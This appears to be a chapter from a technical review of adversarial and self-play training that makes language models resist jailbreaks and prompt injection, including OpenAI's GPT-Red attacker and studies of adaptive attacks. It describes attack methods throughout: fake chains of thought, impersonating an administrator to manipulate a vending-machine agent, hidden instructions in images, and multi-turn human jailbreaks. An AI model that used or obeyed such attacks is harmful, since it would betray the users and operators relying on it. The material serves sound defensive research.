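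*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares training only an attacker or only a defender with training both together. A defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but did less well against attacks from other sources. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and many of its prompts were about disinformation campaigns, whatever request it had started from. When both models learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

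### Attack and defence as a game

Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

min over A of max over D of E [ r(x, y) ]

The attacker model A writes a prompt x, and the defender model D writes a reply y. The score r runs from −1 to 1. A harmful reply scores below zero, a plain refusal scores zero, and a safe and useful reply scores above zero. This is much like the min-max objective for images, except that a reward replaces the loss and a trained model searches for the damaging inputs.

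They proved that the defender model's replies are all safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose some prompt still drew a harmful reply. The attacker model would do best by sending prompts like that one, so the defender model's average score would be below zero. But the defender model could raise its score to zero by refusing everything, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

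The proof describes an end point that real training is unlikely to reach, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof assumes an attacker model that could send any prompt, while a real one uses only the tricks it has found so far. It also defines "safe" as whatever the scoring model rates as safe.

In practice, the rewards also have to make the defender lose if it refuses everything. Liu and colleagues started from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote the harmful ones to look innocent and the harmless ones to look harmful. It won if the defender gave a harmful reply or refused a harmless request. It lost reward if its rewriting made a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful.

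The same model played both attacker and defender, with its reasoning in each role hidden from the other. The table shows how Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did on three sets of existing jailbreaks. Attack success rates are the share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary conversations.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
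|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play was clearly better on WildJailbreak, slightly better on HarmBench and no better on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The WildJailbreak result may slightly overstate its advantage, because the plain requests used in training came from the same collection.

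Attacks that adapted to the model remained a problem. Self-play cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%, but it had trained the model only on single messages, and an attack that plans a whole conversation in advance still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Rewarding the model for answering harmless requests seems to have worked. With self-play, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.8% of harmless test requests, compared with 92.4% before training. Liu and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training on the same model. It blocked almost every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell to 0.4%.

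### Separate models with separate goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) objected to two parts of this design. One was the use of a single model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted cannot be a safe defender, so they trained two separate models, which takes more memory.

Paulus and colleagues also objected to the zero-sum reward. An attacker model that wins whenever the defender model does badly can win by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. The defender's training then goes into coping with confusing prompts. They instead rewarded the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless and fully comply, or treat a harmless request as harmful and avoid the question.

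They also had the judge model compare two replies and pick the better one, because judges are often inconsistent when they score a single reply. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full method cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%, but the researchers had aimed only at attacks in readable language.

Paulus and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, again on Qwen2.5 7B:

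| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the last row, the models wrote their attacks and replies with their newest weights. In the full method, they used a running average of recent weights, which changes more smoothly.

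Most of the improvement on these tests came from fresh attacks and a stable, reliable way of judging replies. Teaching the attacker to improve mattered least of the three. It halved the failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. An attacker that doesn't learn still writes new prompts throughout training, so using one is less of a disadvantage than using a fixed collection of prompts. A better attacker may matter more when the defender is already strong.

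After training with this method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.8%. Liu and colleagues' method scored 72.8% on the same test.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI reported the largest use of self-play for this purpose. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, an attacker model that looks mainly for direct and indirect prompt injections, to make GPT-5.6 harder to attack.

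OpenAI built GPT-Red's training tasks from those it already uses to train its models on useful work, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. The training software pauses one of these tasks and lets GPT-Red, the attacker, edit something that the agent is about to read. Any new skill that OpenAI teaches its models can therefore become a new setting for attacks. Some tasks use images, so GPT-Red might have to hide its instructions in an advert on a web page or in a scanned receipt.

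Under the threat model described earlier, GPT-Red controls only a small part of what the agent reads, but it can test its drafts. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did. It often sees the probabilities the defender gave to the tokens it wrote as well, which is more than many real attackers would get. For direct prompt injection, the tasks extend those of *IH-Challenge*, and GPT-Red writes one message that ranks below the operator's instructions.

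### One round of training

Each round has seven steps. Suppose that a user has asked an agent to search a company's files for interviews with customers.

1. The training software draws this task, with its files and conversation so far, and chooses a defender model to act as the agent.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack must achieve. GPT-Red may rewrite one search result, and its goal is to make the agent upload an internal folder to an outside address. It sees the user's request and the original search result.
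3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender model, reads what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time. The practice runs do not count.
4. The software checks that the submission stays within the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software puts the attack into the search result and lets the agent carry on from there.
6. It works out the rewards. If the agent uploads the folder, GPT-Red has succeeded. If the agent ignores the instruction and finds the interviews, the defender model has. If the agent stops work altogether, GPT-Red has failed, but the defender has not done its job either.
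7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The practice runs in step 3 make GPT-Red more like a human attacker, who learns from each reply. In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker model that they had not trained for the job. With the same number of queries to the defender, it succeeded more often when it could revise one attack repeatedly than when it made separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

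The rewards depend on the kind of attack:

| Attack | What GPT-Red aims for | What the defender model aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | the agent carries out the hidden goal | the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task |
| Direct prompt injection | the reply breaks a higher-ranking instruction | the reply follows that instruction |
| Jailbreak | a reply close to the most harmful possible answer | a refusal or a safe partial answer |

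For jailbreaks, the training software also rejects prompts that do not look like a plausible conversation and prompts that already contain the forbidden content. Without the second check, GPT-Red could put the forbidden content into its own prompt and ask for a translation, which would give a real attacker nothing new.

Even a simple grading program can reward the wrong thing. In one direct-injection task, the operator's instructions banned symbols and emojis, and an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender model trained on many such "failures" might learn to avoid Chinese, which no operator wanted. OpenAI later improved the grading in these tasks to remove ambiguous cases, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

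### Keeping the attacks varied

OpenAI noted in earlier research that automated attackers often reused known strategies or found new ones that did not work. Early versions of GPT-Red also often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against a single defender model.

Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders that resist different attacks. No single attack breaks all of them, so the attacker has to examine each defender for its particular weakness. To test this, they trained an attacker model against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had apparently learned to adapt to its target.

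Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking that model but did worse against others. In self-play, where the defender also learns, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker was keeping its earlier skills as it learned new ones.

The attacks also grew more complicated. Early in training, attacker models mostly wrote commands to ignore previous instructions. Later they produced what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought. This text imitates the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

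In a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and became most robust when trained against the self-play attacker. This supports training the attacker more strongly than Paulus and colleagues' results did, perhaps because the attacker was more capable and could practise before submitting. However, the experiment covered only direct prompt injection.

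GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training took roughly as much computation as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for each of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published training run for safety. Each training run by Paulus and colleagues took at most two days on 16 chips. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models, so the public does not get a model trained to attack.

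### How well GPT-Red attacks

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on the scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. In a blog post, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, while the human contestants had found one in 13%.

Being able to test attacks before submitting them explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both could test their drafts. The scenarios and goals were also fixed in advance, which suits a model that can try many variations quickly. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

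GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent is from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in small businesses. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

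It achieved all three on the live machine by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to Andon Labs, and new safeguards were being tested in July. The experiment shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, although an outsider would first have had to build a good enough simulation.

In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios it had not seen in training. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red also succeeded in some of the harder ones.

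### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that GPT-Red learned against. Wallace and colleagues held back several kinds of data to test whether GPT-5.6 had learned anything beyond these attacks.

They first ran each attack several times against a defender model and measured how often it worked. They then used the less successful half of the attacks for training and the more successful half for testing. This is a harder test than a random split would give, because the model has to resist attacks more effective than any it trained on. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and kept agentic coding out of the attack training entirely.

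| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacks in the contest scenarios | the scenarios | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Contest attacks written by people | the attackers and the scenarios | none succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | the particular attacks | resisted 95.9% |
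| GPT-Red's latest direct injections | the particular attacks | about 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

GPT-5.6 improved most over GPT-5.1 on fake chains of thought, which GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of the time. But these attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 in about 4% of attempts, about 80 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections in general. An average over many attacks can hide a technique that works much better than the rest.

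The held-out attacks may be a better guide to how a model would fare against a determined attacker than the lower failure rates are, because someone who finds a strong attack will keep using it. GPT-5.6 still failed nearly half the time on the hardest of these tests, although some of those failures probably reflect ambiguous tasks or grading mistakes.

The perfect result against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for older models, without adapting them to GPT-5.6.

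The contest exercise used fresh attacks, and its results were slightly worse for the largest model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest version. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Sol after about 18 tries. At the 0.05% success rate for direct injections, it would take nearly 1,400 tries. The tests left out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, so attacking a live product should be harder.

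OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline and that the model did not achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests. That is plausible because the defender gets no reward if it abandons the user's task.

### How much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides their training on attacks, so comparing them cannot isolate GPT-Red's contribution. OpenAI also used earlier, weaker versions of GPT-Red to train models between the two. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that they trained on such attacks as early as GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's blog post puts the start at GPT-5.3.

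Other test results are consistent with the earlier date but do not prove it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of known attacks through connected services such as email, while GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%. Other improvements in safety training could have caused that jump. Resistance to harder attacks through web search and developer tools rose more steadily, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 56.8% for GPT-5.2, 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 came before the trained attackers whichever date is right, so comparisons with it still cover the whole effort.

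A more serious problem is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests. Testing GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which were held out of training, shows that it learned more than a list of prompts. But if GPT-Red never produces a certain kind of attack, that attack will be missing from both the training and those tests, and GPT-5.6 will look safer than it is. Using many defenders reduces this risk by pushing GPT-Red to vary its attacks, but cannot remove it, because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and may share blind spots with the models it attacks.

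The results may also depend on how long the model reasons. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning setting. In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for everyday chat and tested them at their lowest settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new versions resisted known prompt injections about as well as the earlier fast models did. The earlier models may already have been good at this, but the large improvement seen at high settings did not appear in this test.

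GPT-Red also had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. This shows in a test of jailbreaks that adapt and escalate over a conversation, where GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 and the August versions did no better than recent models. OpenAI plans to train future versions of GPT-Red more on these attacks. For now, operators have good evidence that self-play helps against prompt injection, but much weaker evidence that it stops users from talking a model into giving forbidden help.

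## Testing the trained model against new attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 mostly on attacks from the same source as its training data. To find out how a model would handle an attacker who thinks differently, a developer has to test it on attacks that are less and less like that data.

Suppose the bank has trained its assistant on messages claiming that the bank now allows investment advice. It could then test the assistant in four ways, each usually harder to pass than the one above it:

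| Test | For the bank's assistant | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks seen in training | the same claims, slightly reworded | the training worked, and no later update has undone it |
| Held-out attacks | a trick the bank kept out of training, such as posing as an employee | some protection carries over to other known tricks |
| Adaptive attacks | a program that reads each refusal and rewrites its message | this program failed with the attempts it had |
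| Skilled people | experienced attackers who know how the bank trained the assistant | these people failed in the time they had |

Passing a fixed list of attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because the attacks are not adapted to the defence. Passing a test against adaptive attackers is stronger evidence, but only if they tried hard. Almost any defence will survive ten attempts by a weak attacker, so a pass means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had, what they could see and whether they knew how the defence worked. A failure is easier to interpret, since one working attack proves that the model is vulnerable. The developer then needs to know how much effort the attack took.

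### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

The original tests had often replayed old attacks that worked on earlier models. Others had run a standard attack program, such as GCG, with little computing power and no changes to suit the defence. Nasr and colleagues did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack to do better. All their methods repeat the same cycle: propose some attacks, score how close each one came, keep the best, and use them to propose better ones. They used four versions of it:

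- A gradient method works out which changes to the tokens should help. The researchers found this unreliable on language models.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model proposes prompts and trains on their scores.
- In a search, a language model keeps rewriting the most successful prompts so far.
- People do the same by trial and error. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work.

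| Type of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate (share of test cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% for each |
| Training the model | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Safety classifiers | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Secret checks that an attacker should not know about | 2 | over 80% for one, 76% to 95% for the other |

The range in the last row shows how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON, one of the two systems with secret checks, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, hidden instructions probably caused them. The search method beat MELON in 76% of cases without a description of the defence. Once the researchers gave it a full description, it wrote hidden instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

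The three defences that train the model are the most relevant to adversarial training. Meta SecAlign trains a model to resist prompt injection. Fixed attacks had succeeded against it in 2% of cases in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, but the search method succeeded in 96%. StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request from HarmBench. Most of the trained attacker model's successful attacks imitated messages from the operator's system, which the defended models still tended to obey.

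Nasr and colleagues compare this to the early work on images, where networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks had no resistance to stronger ones. They think adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks while the model trains, and then only against the kinds of attack in that search. None of the three trained models faced a learning attacker on the scale of GPT-Red, so their failure does not show that self-play would fail. However, the researchers bypassed Data Sentinel, the other system with secret checks, in every trial even though its detector was trained with a min-max objective, so searching for attacks during training is apparently not enough if the search is too narrow.

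The high success rates show what a well-equipped attacker can achieve. The researchers gave their attacks a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the minimum needed. Against the safety classifiers, the search method also had access to the classifier's confidence in each verdict, which most outsiders don't. A 96% success rate therefore doesn't mean 96% of ordinary attackers would get through. Nasr and colleagues reply that nobody should call a defence secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of security, but an operator that can ban an account after 50 suspicious messages also wants to know whether an attack takes 20 attempts or 20,000.

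They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack that is repeatedly adjusted to raise a judge model's score can end up exploiting the judge's errors instead of beating the defender. A judge that is wrong 2% of the time has little effect on the results of an ordinary test, but a search that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to collect the judge's mistakes.

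Programs still missed attacks that people found. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. Hundreds of people working on the same task have an advantage over one program, but the attackers of a popular product have that advantage too.

### People who use more than one message

Most automated tests send a harmful request in a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to hold conversations instead. The attackers used an ordinary chat window, with no view of the model's internals, and tried to get help with 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench*.

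Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker got only part of an answer, a second one started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A reply counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then a judge model confirmed it. The researchers also ran six automated attacks against the same defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

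| Defence | Broken by at least one program | Broken by people | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA, another way of training refusals | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

The second row shows the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, which attacks a model's activations during training. Six attack programs succeeded on 10% of requests against the trained model, but human red-teamers succeeded on three-quarters. Some red-teamers said the model resisted fictional framings better than other models, and that it was hard to get it to comply again once it had recognised a harmful aim. One found that a favourite trick almost never worked and switched to a different approach, which a program that runs a single method cannot do.

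Part of the gap between the human and automated attacks comes from the set-up. People could send many messages, while the programs could send only one, and 92% of the successful human jailbreaks used more than one message. Li and colleagues also ran the programs on their standard settings, without adapting them to the defences. The experiment therefore cannot separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. Real users have both, so the human figures are closer to what an operator should expect.

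Automated tests can rank defences in the wrong order. Cygnet, a closed model that also uses circuit breakers, had blocked every automated attack in its developers' own tests. Human attackers got past its defences on 70.4% of requests, considerably more often than for the open version in the table.

Red-teamers' results also depend on how well they know the subject. Li and colleagues asked red-teamers to recover specialist biology knowledge from a model that a developer had trained to forget it. The attackers lacked the background and found it hard to make progress in half an hour, so the researchers removed the time limit. The attackers still did worse than on any of the *HarmBench* tests. For dangerous technical topics, a model's resistance to people who are good at persuading chatbots but don't know the subject is weak evidence of its safety, and the developer should also hire attackers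 who do.

### An experiment with Go

With language models, it is often hard to tell why a defence failed. The judge may have made a mistake, or the line between acceptable and forbidden replies may be vague. The board game Go avoids these problems because its rules determine the winner and limit each player's legal moves. The best Go programs also play far better than any human, so a general lack of ability cannot explain a defeat.

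*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attacker program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could remove the blind spot. They began with a version of KataGo that its developer had already tried to repair. From December 2022, the developer had started a small share of training games from positions that showed the ring attack. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took only 8% of the computation used for the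 defence.

The researchers then ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender trained until it beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. When searching a moderate number of positions before each move, the defenders soon beat the attacker they had trained against in more than 95% of games, and they remained resistant to earlier ones. The researchers then tested the final defender against attackers it had not trained against.

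Finally, researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's network design, in case that design had caused the weakness.

| Defended program | Newly trained attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | a new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
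| After nine rounds | ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, continued from the earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network design | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs only about 64 search steps per move to play better than people, so both of its versions in the table were far above human level. The program with the new network design was weaker, and the researchers estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 steps.

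Nearly all the successful attackers used a ring again. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people who know the trick find every version about equally easy to stop. The defenders had trained on many examples and still had not learned the general pattern. Attacks in Go are much more alike than jailbreaks are, so this result is evidence against the hope that training on one attack will also fix a model's behaviour on similar inputs.

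The training did make the program harder to attack. One of the new attackers won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker that still won 42% at the highest setting took about a quarter as much computation to train as the defender had. Defending against known attackers also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if somebody finds a way to produce varied attacks with less computation.

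GPT-Red tries a similar approach for language, using many defenders to keep its attacks varied. The nine rounds of Go used a single line of attackers, each trained from the one before, and all of them kept using the ring attack. The Go experiment is therefore stronger evidence against training on one family of attacks than against self-play with a wide range of attackers. Its attackers also had more access than most users have, since they could query the defender's network on any position any number of times during training.

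For a language model, the corresponding test is to finish training the defender and then train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on fixed, held-out attacks, which is an easier test. In Go, the defenders also did well against old attackers they had already learned to beat.

### What happens after many attempts

A test result can look very different depending on how often the attacker may try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

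1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. In a prompt-injection test on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a success rate of 4.7% for single attempts. With p = 0.047, the formula can be compared with what happened over more attempts:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts. At 100 attempts, it predicts that attackers will succeed in almost every case, but they still failed in 37% of them.

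The likely explanation is that the model's failures cluster in certain scenarios, which the 4.7% average would hide. Suppose that attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the others. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7% (0.63 × 0.075). After ten attempts, attackers will have succeeded in 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34% of all scenarios. After 100, they will have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable ones, or 63% of all scenarios. These figures almost exactly match the measured ones.

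Other mixtures would fit too. Some of the unbroken scenarios may have a tiny failure rate that would show up after 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts may also resemble one another, so 100 attempts might contain only 20 different ideas. Either way, the average rate for single attempts is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. In this example, someone who picks a weak scenario has an even chance of success after nine attempts, while someone who picks a strong one may never succeed.

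Claude Opus 4.6 shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts against it failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 tries, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced this to 57.1%, so most persistent attacks still succeeded. The last two percentages correspond to 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been quite small.

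*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a benchmark in which an attacker model tries to manipulate an agent in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered the agent's earlier replies and could change tactics, but the agent had no memory of earlier messages. On the first message, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs, depending on the agent tested. Over 15 rounds, that rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%.

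More attempts could explain much of this rise, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce at least one success 14% of the time. A comparison with an attacker that had 15 attempts but could not see the replies would best show whether adapting mattered. Either way, a test that stops after the first message makes these models look much safer than they are.

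Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall, losing to attackers in 8.3% and 11.1% of runs, but their failures were spread differently across scenarios. In one scenario, attackers beat Opus in 60% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7%. The 945 published transcripts work out to 15 runs per defender in each scenario, so Opus lost nine of its 15 runs there. It lost about 26 of its 315 runs in total, so that one scenario out of 21 accounted for more than a third of its failures.

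The sample for each scenario is small, and the true rate for Opus in that scenario could be anywhere from 36% to 80%. But 15 of the 21 scenarios separated at least two of the models, and the rankings often differed between scenarios. An operator choosing a model should therefore test it on the tasks it will do, because a good average may hide a weakness on one of those tasks.

A developer who tests with only one attacker model will miss many successful attacks. When Jain and colleagues combined the results of three leading attacker models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three had found alone.

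### How often current models fail

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used uncensored open-weight models as attackers. Five judge models from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

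Two of the attacks were tested on all three models. One was TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts and uses the model's replies to guide the search. The other rewrote each request once, using a persuasion technique, without feedback. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were also tested against fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. The rates below are shares of attack runs, and each full tree search counts as one run.

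| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tricks | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Old attacks rarely succeed any more, even though the study made almost 47,000 attempts with them against each of the two models. Attackers that reword the request still succeed, usually early. Against all three models, the first step of the tree search produced more successes than any later step. The search had only three steps, so skilled people could probably achieve much higher success rates.

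Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Its failures were concentrated in topics where it is easy to invent a respectable reason for asking, such as psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as requests for ransomware, where both Fable models did very well. Fable 5.1 also improved on its predecessor in child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

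It is less clear that the newer model is easier to persuade. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, because the original was no longer the best available. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts, but the rate for persuasion rose 18-fold and the rate for tree search less than twofold. This argument is not conclusive, because a tree search can recover from a badly written first prompt, while a single persuasive rewrite depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question.

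Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the attacks, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), so much of Fable 5's lead on tree search came from its empty replies. Excluding empty replies hardly changed the gap for persuasion.

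An empty reply may come from the model or from a safeguard around it. Franco did not set out to test Anthropic's full set of safeguards, but some may have been active because the tests reached the models through a hosted service. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, has extra safeguards for risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These could help explain why attacks using cyber requests almost never succeeded against either Fable model but succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8. It would be wrong to credit all of that difference to the model's training.

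Franco's study covers only jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates for adaptive prompt injections of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario.

### OpenAI's newer models

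OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to new training methods and describes it as an improvement in the model itself, separate from the classifiers around it. The remaining 8.5% and 41% are probably upper limits on how often the jailbreaks produced real help, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless or useless.

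A deployed system can also depend heavily on safeguards other than the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about two in five of these jailbreaks, yet it was one of the two models that withstood the attacks when FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking leading systems. The tests differed, but the classifiers around Sol probably stopped many attacks that the model would have answered.

OpenAI updated its cheaper models in October. Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarises the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the update:

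| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted direct prompt injection | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Resisted indirect prompt injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |

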